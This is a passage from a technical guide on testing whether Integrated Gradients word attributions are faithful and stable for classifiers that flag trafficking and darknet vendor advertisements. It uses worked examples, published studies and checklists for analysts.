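A bent path is worth using if it has already done better than the straight path on the agency's own classifier, for example at finding planted tokens in texts unrelated to the case. Every method in that comparison has to use the same baseline, or the analyst can't tell whether the path or the baseline caused the improvement. If the analyst uses a bent path, the report should name the variant, give its completeness gap and show the standard result beside it.

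As with the baseline, the analyst should choose the path before seeing any attributions for the text. Four paths and four baselines give 16 sets of attributions for one advertisement. If the analyst keeps the set that highlights "cash" because it looks right, the result reflects the analyst's suspicion as well as the classifier. An analyst who has already compared several variants on the text should report all of them, including those in which "cash" received little attribution.

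## Testing whether the attributions are faithful

Attributions can follow the formula exactly and still leave out what an investigator wants to know. The two small classifiers from the comparison with the sequential method are an example. Here $x_1$ stands for "cash" and $x_2$ for "sunday". The AND classifier needs both words, and the OR classifier needs either one:

$$\text{AND: } x_1x_2 \qquad\qquad \text{OR: } x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

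For an advertisement with both words and a baseline with neither, the slope for "cash" along the straight path is $\alpha$ in the AND classifier and $1-\alpha$ in the OR classifier. Both slopes average ½ over the path, so Integrated Gradients gives each word ½ in both classifiers. But removing "cash" lowers the AND score by 1 and leaves the OR score unchanged.

Switching to another attribution method may not help. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry has to split the total of 1 equally, so Shapley values are also ½ and ½. No other pair of numbers could fully describe the AND classifier either, because its score falls by 1 whether "cash", "sunday" or both are removed. Each word would need an attribution of 1 to match the effect of removing it alone, but the two attributions would have to add up to 1 to match the effect of removing both.

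Four scores are enough to distinguish the classifiers. The quantity $F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$ measures how much the words interact, and is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations that score pairs of tokens for a similar reason. When a fact-checking model matches a name in a claim to the same name in the evidence, highlighting each name separately doesn't show the match.

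### Removing the highlighted words

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing words and scoring the text again. If $R$ is the set of top-ranked words, the two standard measures are:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(\text{full text}) - F(\text{text without } R)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = F(\text{full text}) - F(R \text{ alone})$$

Suppose the classifier gives an advertisement a 0.90 probability of being high risk. Without the top-ranked words the probability is 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those words it is 0.70, so sufficiency is 0.20. High comprehensiveness means the classifier depended on the words, and low sufficiency means the words are almost enough to produce the prediction by themselves. Both measures depend on how many words count as top-ranked, so Sun averages them over several cut-offs.

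The AND and OR classifiers show how differently the two measures can judge the same attributions. Both words tie for first place, so take either one as the top-ranked word:

| Classifier | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 (best possible) | 1 (worst possible) |
| OR | 0 (worst possible) | 0 (best possible) |

The attributions in both rows are ½ and ½, and both are calculated correctly. The measures differ because the classifiers combine the words differently.

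A comprehensiveness of 0.55 also means little without a comparison. Suppose the analyst removes the same number of random words and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50. That is a fall of 0.40, so removing the top-ranked words instead lowers the probability by only 0.15 more.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how often this comparison changes the verdict. They removed steps from the written reasoning of ten large language models and judged comprehensiveness by its raw score and by comparison with removing random steps. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. One model had a raw score of 0.95 on a set of common-sense questions, yet the chosen steps beat only 19% of the random sets.

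Removing words also creates text unlike what the classifier was trained on. Without "town", "sunday" and "cash", the advertisement about Mia becomes "new in here till ask for mia only". Its score might fall because the classifier relied on those words or because it responds unpredictably to broken sentences. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to tests that scramble the top-ranked pixels of a photograph.

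Random controls partly address this objection, because they leave gaps too. But the gaps may not be equally disruptive, since random sets often include words such as "in" and "for", while the top-ranked words are more often nouns. An analyst can make the comparison fairer by drawing random words that are the same parts of speech as the top-ranked ones.

Sufficiency is hard to interpret without such controls. For example, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports that the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients, averaged over five training runs, was 0.128 with the top 1% of words and 0.124 with the top 10%. SHAP's figures were almost the same. Perhaps both methods found the few words that determine the prediction. But if the classifier gives a nearly empty document about the same probability, any handful of words would score about as well.

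For the classifier that had been through the paper's fairness procedure, sufficiency was worse with the top 10% of words kept (0.257) than with the top 1% (0.168). If sufficiency measured only how much useful information the kept words contain, it should normally improve as more words are kept. Unfamiliar fragments could explain why it got worse, though the figures don't prove it.

### Comparing different ways of removing words

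Instead of leaving gaps, an analyst can fill them with other words. Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations both ways. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out tokens that strongly indicate a label. They then calculated how much of the prediction survived:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{F(\text{altered text}) - F(\text{empty text})}{F(\text{full text}) - F(\text{empty text})}$$

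They repeated this with random sets of the same size, using 50 sets per text for large language models and 100 for BERT. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so chance would produce about 50%.

Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a score of 0.78. The empty text scores 0.50, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive":

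| Other words | Text the model receives | Score | Share retained | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | gorgeous seductive | 0.72 | 79% | 92% |
| Replaced | gorgeous a seductive an | 0.61 | 39% | 68% |

The main experiment tested explanations from attention weights and from plain gradients on seven language models and four tasks. In 5 of the 28 comparisons for attention, switching from deletion to replacement moved the win rate across 55%, the level that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text does more damage.

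With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50%. Fourteen of the 18 used plain gradients, which sometimes ranked the word "a" above every adjective in a review. However, half of the 18 were within five points of 50%, so "worse than random" overstates how badly many of them did.

Neither way of removing words provides a neutral reference. "Gorgeous a seductive an" has nearly the right length, but nobody would write it. Replacement words can also give the classifier new hints. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as a sign that the explanation is uncertain. When the results agree, as they did for another model on the same task (77.3% and 77.5%), the evidence is stronger.

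They tested Integrated Gradients only on BERT. They describe its results as strong, but in their table it did significantly better than random for 0% of the texts in each of the five datasets. Other methods also did poorly. Only three of the twenty combinations of method and dataset had any significant results: LIME on short film reviews, and attention and plain gradients on long ones.

The statistical test may partly explain the 0% result. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Their correction for testing many texts compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.10 \times k/500$. If they applied it across the 500 texts in a dataset, as their description suggests, no text could count as significant unless at least 50 did. Integrated Gradients could beat 80 of the 100 random sets on every text and still get 0%. So the result doesn't show that its highlights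 were no better than random, but it isn't evidence that they were strong either.

### Planting the right answer

A removal test doesn't show which words the classifier used. Bastings and colleagues knew which words it used in their comparison of baselines because they had planted them. Besides the single token and the ordered pair, they planted two tokens that determined the label only when they appeared together.

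Real shortcuts can also involve several words. Classifiers trained on film reviews have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review.

For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a token's presence wasn't unusual in itself. BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the altered classifier still worked for its original task. In another version of the test, the planted token contradicted the text's original label. The results were very similar, which makes it unlikely that ordinary words were contributing much to the prediction.

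The effect of the baseline on these results has already come up, but the comparison with other methods matters too. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted ones, as a range over the three datasets:

| Method on BERT | One token | Two tokens together | Two tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 87–99% | 96–100% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 98–100% | 59–88% | 71–78% |
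| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 69–99% | 50–62% | 47–71% |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 29–59% | 35–58% | 31–50% |

The best method takes the gradient at the actual text and measures its length for each token, without a baseline or path. Length has no sign, so the method can't show whether "cash" raised or lowered the score. An investigator could use it to find influential words, then delete them to see whether they raised or lowered the score.

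With the mask baseline, Integrated Gradients' success at finding the single token in toxic comments fell from 69% to 27% when it explained the probability instead of the logit. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the same nine results as multiplying the gradient at the actual text by the embedding. A likely reason is that BERT's rescaling undoes the shrinkage along the path, so every point on the path gives the same ranking.

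The best choice also depends on the network. On LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text in sequence, Integrated Gradients with logits found the single planted token at least 99% of the time. The size of the gradient found it in only 29% to 37% of toxic comments. An agency therefore can't apply a ranking of methods from one kind of classifier to another.

Finding a single decisive planted token is an easy test, so success is only limited evidence that the attribution method is faithful, though failure is a clear warning. The test also uses a retrained copy rather than the classifier that scored the case, so the analyst has to check the actual document separately.

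### The impossibility theorem

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which they published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, limits what anyone can infer from the attributions of a complete and linear method such as Integrated Gradients. Besides those two axioms, it relies on two conditions:

- The class of possible models is flexible enough that a model can change its behaviour near the text and compensate elsewhere, leaving the attribution unchanged. Neural networks can do this.
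- The question concerns behaviour near the text, such as whether slightly increasing a feature raises the score, and the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood.

Two models can then share an attribution but react in opposite ways when the feature increases. A rule that turns attributions into answers has the same probability $p$ of answering "raises" for both. It is right about one model with probability $p$ and about the other with probability $1-p$:

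$$p + (1 - p) = 1$$

In the worst case, the rule's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which is the total you would get by flipping a coin. A cleverer way of reading the attributions doesn't help, because they contain nothing that distinguishes the two models.

Integrated Gradients may be more reliable on trained models than in the theorem's worst case, since training doesn't choose the worst possible model. The planted-token results suggest this, because Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline found the single token that decided the label far more often than chance would. But the theorem is about a different task, inferring how the score responds to changes near the text. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that task more directly on tables and images, and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. It is still unknown whether it does better on text.

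The theorem also does not apply to some questions, such as the effect of changing one word when the baseline differs from the text only at that word. An analyst who knows more about the classifier, for example that its score rises steadily along the whole path, can also rule out many of the troublesome models.

Querying the model directly avoids the problem because the analyst no longer has to infer its behaviour from an attribution. To learn what deleting "cash" does to this advertisement, the analyst needs just one extra score. A broader question might be how often deleting "cash" lowers the score across many random variants of the advertisement. By a standard bound known as Hoeffding's inequality, estimating that share to within $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence takes at most

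$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent variants. For a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is 738. Each variant needs two scores, one with "cash" and one without.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for querying the model directly, and their example takes about 20,000 model evaluations. Integrated Gradients usually needs far fewer, but 20,000 evaluations would take roughly half a minute at the speed Aghababaei's team reported for its RoBERTa model.

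Direct queries still can't show how the classifier would handle variants unlike those the analyst tried. They are also less informative when the variants don't resemble the text the classifier was trained on.

### Changes the model was trained to handle

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by the company Guide Labs, makes this last point part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution must meet two conditions. Agreement means that it predicts how the score will change when someone alters the input, to within a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

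$$|\Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}}| \le \xi$$

Deleting words is a valid test only if training prepared the model for text with missing words. Otherwise, its score for a text without "cash" is a response to unfamiliar input, and predicting that score perfectly would reveal little about the role of "cash" in ordinary advertisements.

Guide Labs argues that methods applied after ordinary training can't guarantee both conditions. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, not of removing a word, and removal tests often use input unlike the text the model trained on. The company trained its own diffusion model, Steerling-8B, on masked text, so it measures each token's importance by masking that token.

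The company has an interest in this conclusion because it built a model to meet the definition. The validity condition is still useful because it explains why two ways of removing words can produce such different results. But training on masked text doesn't guarantee that importance scores will match the effect of every alteration. In the OR classifier, each word would get an importance of zero, and adding the two scores would wrongly predict that masking both words changes nothing, even if the model handles masked words perfectly.

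An agency can apply part of this idea to an ordinary classifier by masking random words in the advertisements while fine-tuning it on their original labels. The classifier then learns to estimate the label from the remaining words, so the test now measures how much a word adds to the rest of the text. If "cash" almost always appears next to "only", masking "cash" may barely change the score, because "only" still gives the classifier the same clue.

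The agency should also do any masked training before it starts using the classifier. Basu and Chakraborty object to F-Fidelity, a test that fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before evaluating its explanations, because the results then describe the modified model. If the original classifier flagged the advertisement, an investigator needs to know about that one.

### Do the measures fail more than the methods?

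A reader might take a highlight on "cash" to mean that the classifier would have scored the advertisement lower without the word, or that the word was enough to trigger the flag. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that faithfulness measures often disagree because they test different readings of the same highlight.

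They prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a measure called infidelity can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. An invented case shows how. The full advertisement scores 0.90, and one explanation highlights "cash" while another highlights "sunday":

| Highlighted word | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
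| "cash" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "sunday" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

"Cash" scores better on comprehensiveness, and "sunday" scores better on sufficiency. This could happen if other words lower the score and "cash" offsets them, while "sunday" is a strong signal by itself.

Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict the size of each change. For a change $I$ to the input, it compares the attributions' prediction with the actual fall in the score and averages the squared errors:

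$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [F(x) - F(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

For the AND classifier, the attributions predict that removing one word will lower the output by ½, but it actually falls by 1. They correctly predict a fall of 1 when both words are removed. If the three removals are equally likely, infidelity is $(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 0)/3 = \tfrac16$. It is also ⅙ for the OR classifier, where the errors have the opposite sign. Attributions of ⅔ each would reduce the AND classifier's infidelity to ⅑, but they would add up to 1⅓ and violate completeness. A method can therefore have higher infidelity because it satisfies completeness.

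Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the measure according to what the explanation is meant to establish. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit, and find that the purpose of the notices determines some choices but not others. For an investigator, comprehensiveness is the relevant measure for the claim "the classifier flagged the advertisement because of these words", and sufficiency is the relevant measure for "these words were enough". If a report states that "cash" contributed 0.7 and readers will take 0.7 to be the effect of deleting the word, the relevant measure is infidelity.

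Sarpong and Commey instead recommend using several different measures, because a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another. This advice is sound as long as the analyst reports the results separately, because averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency would combine measures of two different things. *XAI-Units* (2025) also points out that such scores usually give only a rough idea of how one method performs relative to others, because nobody knows the true attributions.

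Researchers have also tested the measures themselves. Chan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, defined a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D = P(\text{measure prefers } u \text{ to } v \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v)$$

Testing a faithfulness measure requires knowing which explanation is more faithful, which is difficult. We can't safely assume that a method's output beats random highlights, because Basu and Chakraborty often found win rates below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited models so that the reason for an answer was known. For example, if a model answers that Rihanna isn't a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer, a good measure should score that explanation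 higher than one about how many albums she has sold. Basu and Chakraborty cite this work as evidence that no single measure suits every task.

There is therefore a good case that flawed measures explain many apparent failures of attribution methods. But Integrated Gradients still missed many of the planted tokens in the planted-token test, which removes no words and has a known answer. A failure on that test should worry an analyst more than a poor sufficiency score.

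Human judgement can't establish whether attributions are faithful either. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much explanations from three language models overlapped with the words that people had marked as reasons. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image classifier may recognise a butterfly partly from the leaf it sits on, so an accurate explanation would highlight pixels outside the outline that a person draws around the butterfly.

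### Testing one document

The analyst can test the explanation of a single advertisement without retraining the classifier. In the advertisement about Mia, "cash", "town" and "sunday" have the largest positive attributions. The analyst first writes down the claim to test: "The classifier's high-risk score depended more on these three words than on other words in the advertisement." The analyst then checks this claim with a comprehensiveness test.

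The advertisement has 11 words, so there are 165 possible sets of three. That is few enough to test all of them instead of drawing random sets. The analyst deletes each set in turn and records how far the logit falls from 2.1. For the other way of removing words, the analyst replaces each set with words from ordinary advertisements, repeats this 20 times with different replacements and averages the results. The whole test takes 3,465 scores. In a longer document, the analyst can use 200 random sets with the same number of tokens as the highlighted words. Suppose the results are:

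| Other words or gaps | Fall in the logit | Other sets with a smaller fall | Share of all sets with a fall at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps (deletion) | 1.7 | 158 of 164 | 7 of 165, or 4% |
| Other words (replacement) | 1.1 | 139 of 164 | 26 of 165, or 16% |

The highlighted words matter more than most others in both rows, but the evidence is clearly weaker with replacement. The analyst should report both results and not call the explanation "confirmed".

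Next, the analyst deletes the highlighted words singly and in pairs to find out how they work together. For "cash" and "sunday", the falls might follow one of these patterns:

| How the classifier uses the words | Without "cash" | Without "sunday" | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Each counts separately | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

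The analyst can also rank the 11 words without gradients by deleting each one by itself and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. If deleting the top three words in this ranking together lowers the score more than deleting the top three from Integrated Gradients, the analyst should present the deletion results first. They are also easier to explain to an officer. If deleting the words highlighted by Integrated Gradients has no more effect than deleting most other sets of three, the analyst should not tell anyone that the classifier flagged the advertisement because of those words.

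## Testing whether the attributions are stable

Integrated Gradients involves no randomness once the baseline, path and number of steps are fixed, so two runs on the same classifier and advertisement should give the same attributions, apart from small rounding differences. If "cash" gets 0.70 in one run and 0.52 in the next, the program has a fault. For example, the programmer may have forgotten to turn off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network. By contrast, attributions from methods that draw random samples, such as LIME and Expected Gradients, vary between runs.

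Repeating an identical run can therefore catch a programming error but not much else. It is more useful to change something that should not matter, such as the software package, a few harmless words, the random seed used in training, or the attribution method. If the highlighted words change, the analyst has to find out why.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure compares the top-ranked words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of top words from two runs, their overlap is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

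$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two lists of five words have two words in common. Together they contain eight different words, so the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. Sharing three words gives 3/7, or 0.43, and sharing four gives 4/6, or 0.67.

Whether an overlap is better than chance depends on the length of the text. Two random lists of five words from an 11-word advertisement share 25/11, or about 2.3 words, on average, so an overlap of 0.25 is no better than chance. In a 200-word advertisement, random lists would share only about 0.1 words on average, so the same overlap would be far above chance.

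Rank correlation uses the whole ranking. Kendall's version counts the pairs of words that both runs put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, $D$. With $n$ words and no ties, it is:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose one run ranks four words as "cash", "town", "sunday", "new", and another ranks them as "cash", "sunday", "new", "town". Four of the six pairs keep their order and two change it, so $\tau$ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. In a long text, most pairs are of words with attributions near zero, whose order hardly matters, so $\tau$ can be low even when the top words are identical.

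Neither the overlap nor the correlation measures the size of the attributions. Both are still 1 if every attribution halves, so the analyst should also compare the unscaled attributions and count the words whose attributions change sign.

The overlap between explanations that *should* differ is a useful baseline. PyPI's page for transformers-interpret includes attributions for a sentence about a new Macbook, calculated separately for the labels "technology", "sports" and "finance". The five highest tokens for "technology" are "silicon", "the", "Mac", "apple" and the full stop. "The", "apple" and the full stop are also in the top five for "sports", an overlap of 0.43, while the overlap between "technology" and "finance" is only 0.11. An overlap of 0.43 between two runs that are meant to explain the same thing is therefore weak evidence that the attributions are stable.

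### One advertisement, two packages

VendorLink, a 2023 study by Saxena and three colleagues that is included in the 2026 thesis, is the clearest warning from crime research that attributions can be unstable. They trained a BERT classifier to recognise 3,896 vendors from their darknet advertisements, then used word attributions to see what it relied on. Captum and transformers-interpret gave different attributions for the same advertisement. Captum alone also gave different attributions for similar advertisements from one vendor.

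The evidence consists of shaded pictures, with no measure of overlap or correlation, so readers can't tell how often the packages disagree or by how much. The account also doesn't specify which Captum algorithm or baseline was used. Still, the finding matters to investigators because Saxena and colleagues applied a similar approach to escort advertisements.

Saxena suggests that the inconsistencies may come from computing attributions through the CLS marker instead of from the entire advertisement. This alone is unlikely to explain why the packages disagree, because a BERT classifier's answer normally comes from the CLS position, which by then holds information from the whole advertisement. Any package that explains the answer therefore has to trace it back through that position. The marker could account for the disagreement only if the two runs used it differently, for example if one computed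 attributions for the vendor's logit and the other for one of the numbers that represent the marker inside the model.

The two packages are also not fully independent, because transformers-interpret runs on Captum and, according to PyPI, mainly uses Integrated Gradients. If both runs used that method with the same model, text, score, layer, baseline and number of steps, they should have produced the same numbers, so at least one of these probably differed.

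The two pictures in the VendorLink study show the same predicted vendor, but one gives a probability of 1.00 and the other gives 0.00. The attribution totals also differ, at 1.61 and 3.20. The 0.00 may be only a display error. But if the model did calculate that probability, its inputs or weights differed between the two runs, and the packages were explaining different predictions.

An analyst who faces the same disagreement can test the possible causes one at a time:

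| Possible cause | Likely effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs or weights | Almost any change | Compare the logits inside both packages with the classifier's normal logits |
| Different score or class | Changed order, sometimes reversed signs | Explain the same class's logit in both |
| Different layer | Effects of word position mixed with those of words | Attribute to word embeddings in both |
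| Different baseline | Changed order and total | Print the baseline's tokens and its score |
| Too few steps | Numerical error | Double the steps in both |
| Different rescaling | Changed shades, usually the same order | Compare the unscaled attributions |

Different baselines are a plausible cause of the discrepancy. The researchers joined each advertisement's title and description with a SEP marker, so every text had a marker in the middle as well as at the ends. One program could keep the middle marker in the baseline while another replaced it with padding.

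Investigators can easily end up with different settings by copying different published examples. Captum's film-review tutorial uses padding as its baseline and computes attributions for the logit, whereas Seldon's example computes them for the probability. TextAttack's notebook includes the embeddings of word positions.

Even expert advice conflicts on which model output to explain. Lightrun's *Comment on IG tutorial on text*, a copy of a discussion among Captum users, quotes the method's inventors as recommending the softmax probability. The user who started the discussion had noticed that Captum's tutorial did the opposite.

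The choice of score alone can change the top-ranked token in many texts. In the planted-token experiment by Bastings and colleagues, switching from logit to probability cut the success rate on toxic comments from 69% to 27%, so the top-ranked token must have changed in at least 42% of the comments.

### Small edits

An edit is a fair test of stability if it leaves the meaning, the prediction and the evidence available to the classifier almost unchanged. What counts as evidence depends on the task. Changing "till" to "until" should make little difference to a classifier that estimates trafficking risk, but it could matter a lot to one that recognises vendors by their spelling.

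Converting an advertisement to lowercase would preserve its meaning but remove some of the author's style, so a change in the attributions could be appropriate. Saxena describes one darknet vendor who writes entirely in capitals. A BERT model that distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters identified vendors better than one that doesn't, with a macro-F1 score of 0.90 against 0.88. Macro-F1 combines missed advertisements and false matches and gives every vendor equal weight.

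After an edit, the analyst should compare attributions only for words that appear in both versions. Edits that lengthen a text need extra care because they move later words to new positions and may push the end of a long document past the classifier's length limit.

These complications also affect the advertisements in the VendorLink study, which were similar but not identical. The same word could have had different neighbours, a different position or a baseline of a different length. An analyst could turn one advertisement into the other one change at a time, recording the logit and the attributions after each change. The analyst could then trace a sudden shift in the attributions to a specific edit.

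Attributions can change completely even when the score doesn't change at all. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$:

| Input | Score | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.01, 1.00) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs in the two rows are almost the same, but the smaller number gets all the credit, and a different number is smaller in each row. Both sets of attributions are correct. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so any amount of credit can move from one feature to another while the score and the baseline stay the same. In BERT, whose functions are smoother, the attributions would change steeply instead of jumping, but the two can look much the same to an analyst who makes one small edit.

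Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, showed how large the effect can be in images. They compared a photograph of a flower with a slightly altered copy that the network still classified correctly. The 1,000 most important pixels in each image, according to Integrated Gradients, overlapped by only 0.1%, and Kendall's correlation between the two heatmaps was 0.26. This was one example, and the researchers had chosen the alteration to disturb the heatmap, so we can infer little from it about how often ordinary edits would do the same. Someone who wants to mislead an investigator can manipulate an explanation, so a text from an interested party deserves more edit tests than one from a neutral source.

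Chen and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty for large changes in attribution between an image and its slight variants. For the same flower, the attributions from the two networks trained this way kept about 59% and 60% of their top pixels, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.70. They still calculated the attributions with Integrated Gradients, so much of the original instability must have come from the network itself.

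Training a network to keep its predictions stable protects its attributions less than training it to keep the attributions themselves stable. If a small change to the input shifts one attribution by +5 and another by −5, the shifts cancel and the prediction stays the same, but the explanation changes a lot. Chen and colleagues prove that the two kinds of training are equivalent for a simple class of one-layer networks. For deeper networks, their penalty gave consistently more stable attributions on four image datasets.

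### Retraining with another seed

A random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training texts. A developer who changes only the seed gets a different classifier that they could equally well have deployed.

Saxena trained the vendor classifier with five seeds, and the macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.90. On a much smaller dataset of 3,612 advertisements, five seeds gave scores from 0.78 to 0.83. Performance on the larger dataset therefore depended little on the seed. But Saxena compared only performance, and classifiers that perform equally well can rely on different words. Two classifiers that each label 90% of advertisements correctly could even disagree on as many as 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different ones.

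Suppose "cash" and "only" always appear together in the training data. One random seed might produce a classifier that responds only to "cash", and another might produce one that responds only to "only". Both score every ordinary advertisement the same way, but Integrated Gradients assigns all the attribution to "cash" in the first and to "only" in the second. Deleting "cash" changes the first classifier's score but not the second's. The attributions differ because the classifiers differ, and each set is accurate for its own classifier.

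In other cases, the classifiers agree on every real version of the text but still get different attributions. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if "cash" and "only" are present and 0 if they are absent, and compare two classifiers:

$$F_A = x_1x_2, \qquad F_B = x_1^3x_2$$

Both score 1 if the advertisement contains both words and 0 otherwise, so deleting words can't distinguish them. Yet on the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $F_A$ gives each word ½, while $F_B$ gives:

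$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 3\alpha^3\,d\alpha = \frac34, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^3\,d\alpha = \frac14$$

The attributions differ only because the two models give different outputs on blends between absent and present words, which no real advertisement contains. Since the outputs differ there, the change from ½ to ¾ doesn't violate implementation invariance. But an investigator cares about real advertisements, and for that purpose the change makes the explanation unstable.

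An analyst with several retrained classifiers can tell these two situations apart by deleting the highlighted words, one at a time and together, and measuring how each classifier's score changes. If the changes differ, the classifiers use the words differently. If the changes match but the attributions don't, the analyst should report the deletion results and put little weight on the exact attributions.

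Retraining also tests a broader claim than most cases require. The claim that this classifier relied on "cash" concerns only the copy that flagged the advertisement, and it can be true even if no other copy relies on that word. Showing that classifiers trained on these advertisements rely on "cash" requires retraining with several seeds. An agency should test this broader claim if it wants to learn about its training data or plans to replace its classifier every few months.

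### Another attribution method

Different attribution methods often disagree, even on a classifier whose deciding word is known. In the planted-token experiment, the success rates on short SST2 film reviews imply that Integrated Gradients and gradient size ranked different tokens highest in at least 28% of reviews with a mask baseline, and in at least 70% with a zero baseline. On the longer IMDB reviews, Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline also had a 99% success rate, so the two methods nearly always agreed.

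Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. For example, Integrated Gradients credits both words in the OR classifier, even though deleting either one alone has no effect.

Other disagreements affect only the sizes of the attributions. In the earlier example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation divided the total differently but ranked the features the same way. Investigators can use either method to find the most influential feature, but they have to name the method if they quote a percentage.

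Agreement between methods can also mislead, because related methods can share a weakness. For example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline missed planted tokens as often as the gradient multiplied by the embedding did. A method that works differently, such as deleting each word and rescoring the text, provides a better check. The analyst should present each method's ranking separately, because averaging them would hide their disagreement.

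### A stable explanation can still be wrong

Explanations can be stable and still be useless as a description of the model. A program that always highlights the longest word in an advertisement would pass every test that changes the random seed, because it doesn't use the classifier. It would also pass most tests that edit the text.

Integrated Gradients does use the classifier, but it can make the same mistake on every run. With a zero baseline, it missed the planted token in most SST2 reviews, and it would miss the token in the same reviews if run again. If everyone uses the same default setting, these mistakes can look like a consensus.

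Instability doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. In the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, the attributions jump because the function itself changes which number it depends on, and a smoother explanation would hide this. Stability tests show how much the attributions depend on circumstances the analyst didn't mean to ask about. The analyst still needs the deletion and replacement tests to find out whether a highlighted word matters to the classifier.

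### Repeat runs for one advertisement

Before looking at any results, the analyst should write down which runs to make, how many top words to compare and how much change in the score to tolerate. For a short advertisement, these runs are affordable:

1. Repeat the original calculation with identical settings, then with twice as many steps. The first repeat should match to several decimals, and the second should change the attributions very little.
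2. Run a second package with the same class, score, layer, baseline and number of steps. Compare the logits before comparing the attributions.
3. Make about ten small edits that suit the classifier's task. Keep those that leave the label unchanged and the logit within the chosen limit, and report how many failed.
4. If retraining is possible, train about five copies with different seeds. Record each copy's logit for the advertisement, its attributions and the effect of deleting the top words.
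5. Rank the words by deleting each one and scoring the text again.

The advertisement about Mia originally had "cash", "town" and "sunday" as its top three words. Some invented results show how the analyst might read the repeats:

| Run | Logit | Top three words | Overlap with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | 2.1 | cash, town, sunday | 1 |
| Second package, matched settings | 2.1 | cash, town, sunday | 1 |
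| "till" changed to "until" | 2.1 | cash, sunday, town | 1 |
| "mia" changed to "ana" | 2.0 | cash, sunday, new | 0.5 |
| Another seed | 1.9 | cash, sunday, only | 0.5 |
| Deleting each word | 2.1 | cash, sunday, only | 0.5 |

The analyst can report that "cash" and "sunday" ranked in the top three in all six repeats, but should say that the ranking of "town" depended on the run. That word dropped out of the top three after a change of name, a change of seed and a change of method. An average overlap of 0.75 would not show this difference between the words. If the second package had returned a logit of 0.4 instead of 2.1, the analyst would have to find the error before using either package's attributions.

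## What attributions revealed in trafficking and court-record classifiers

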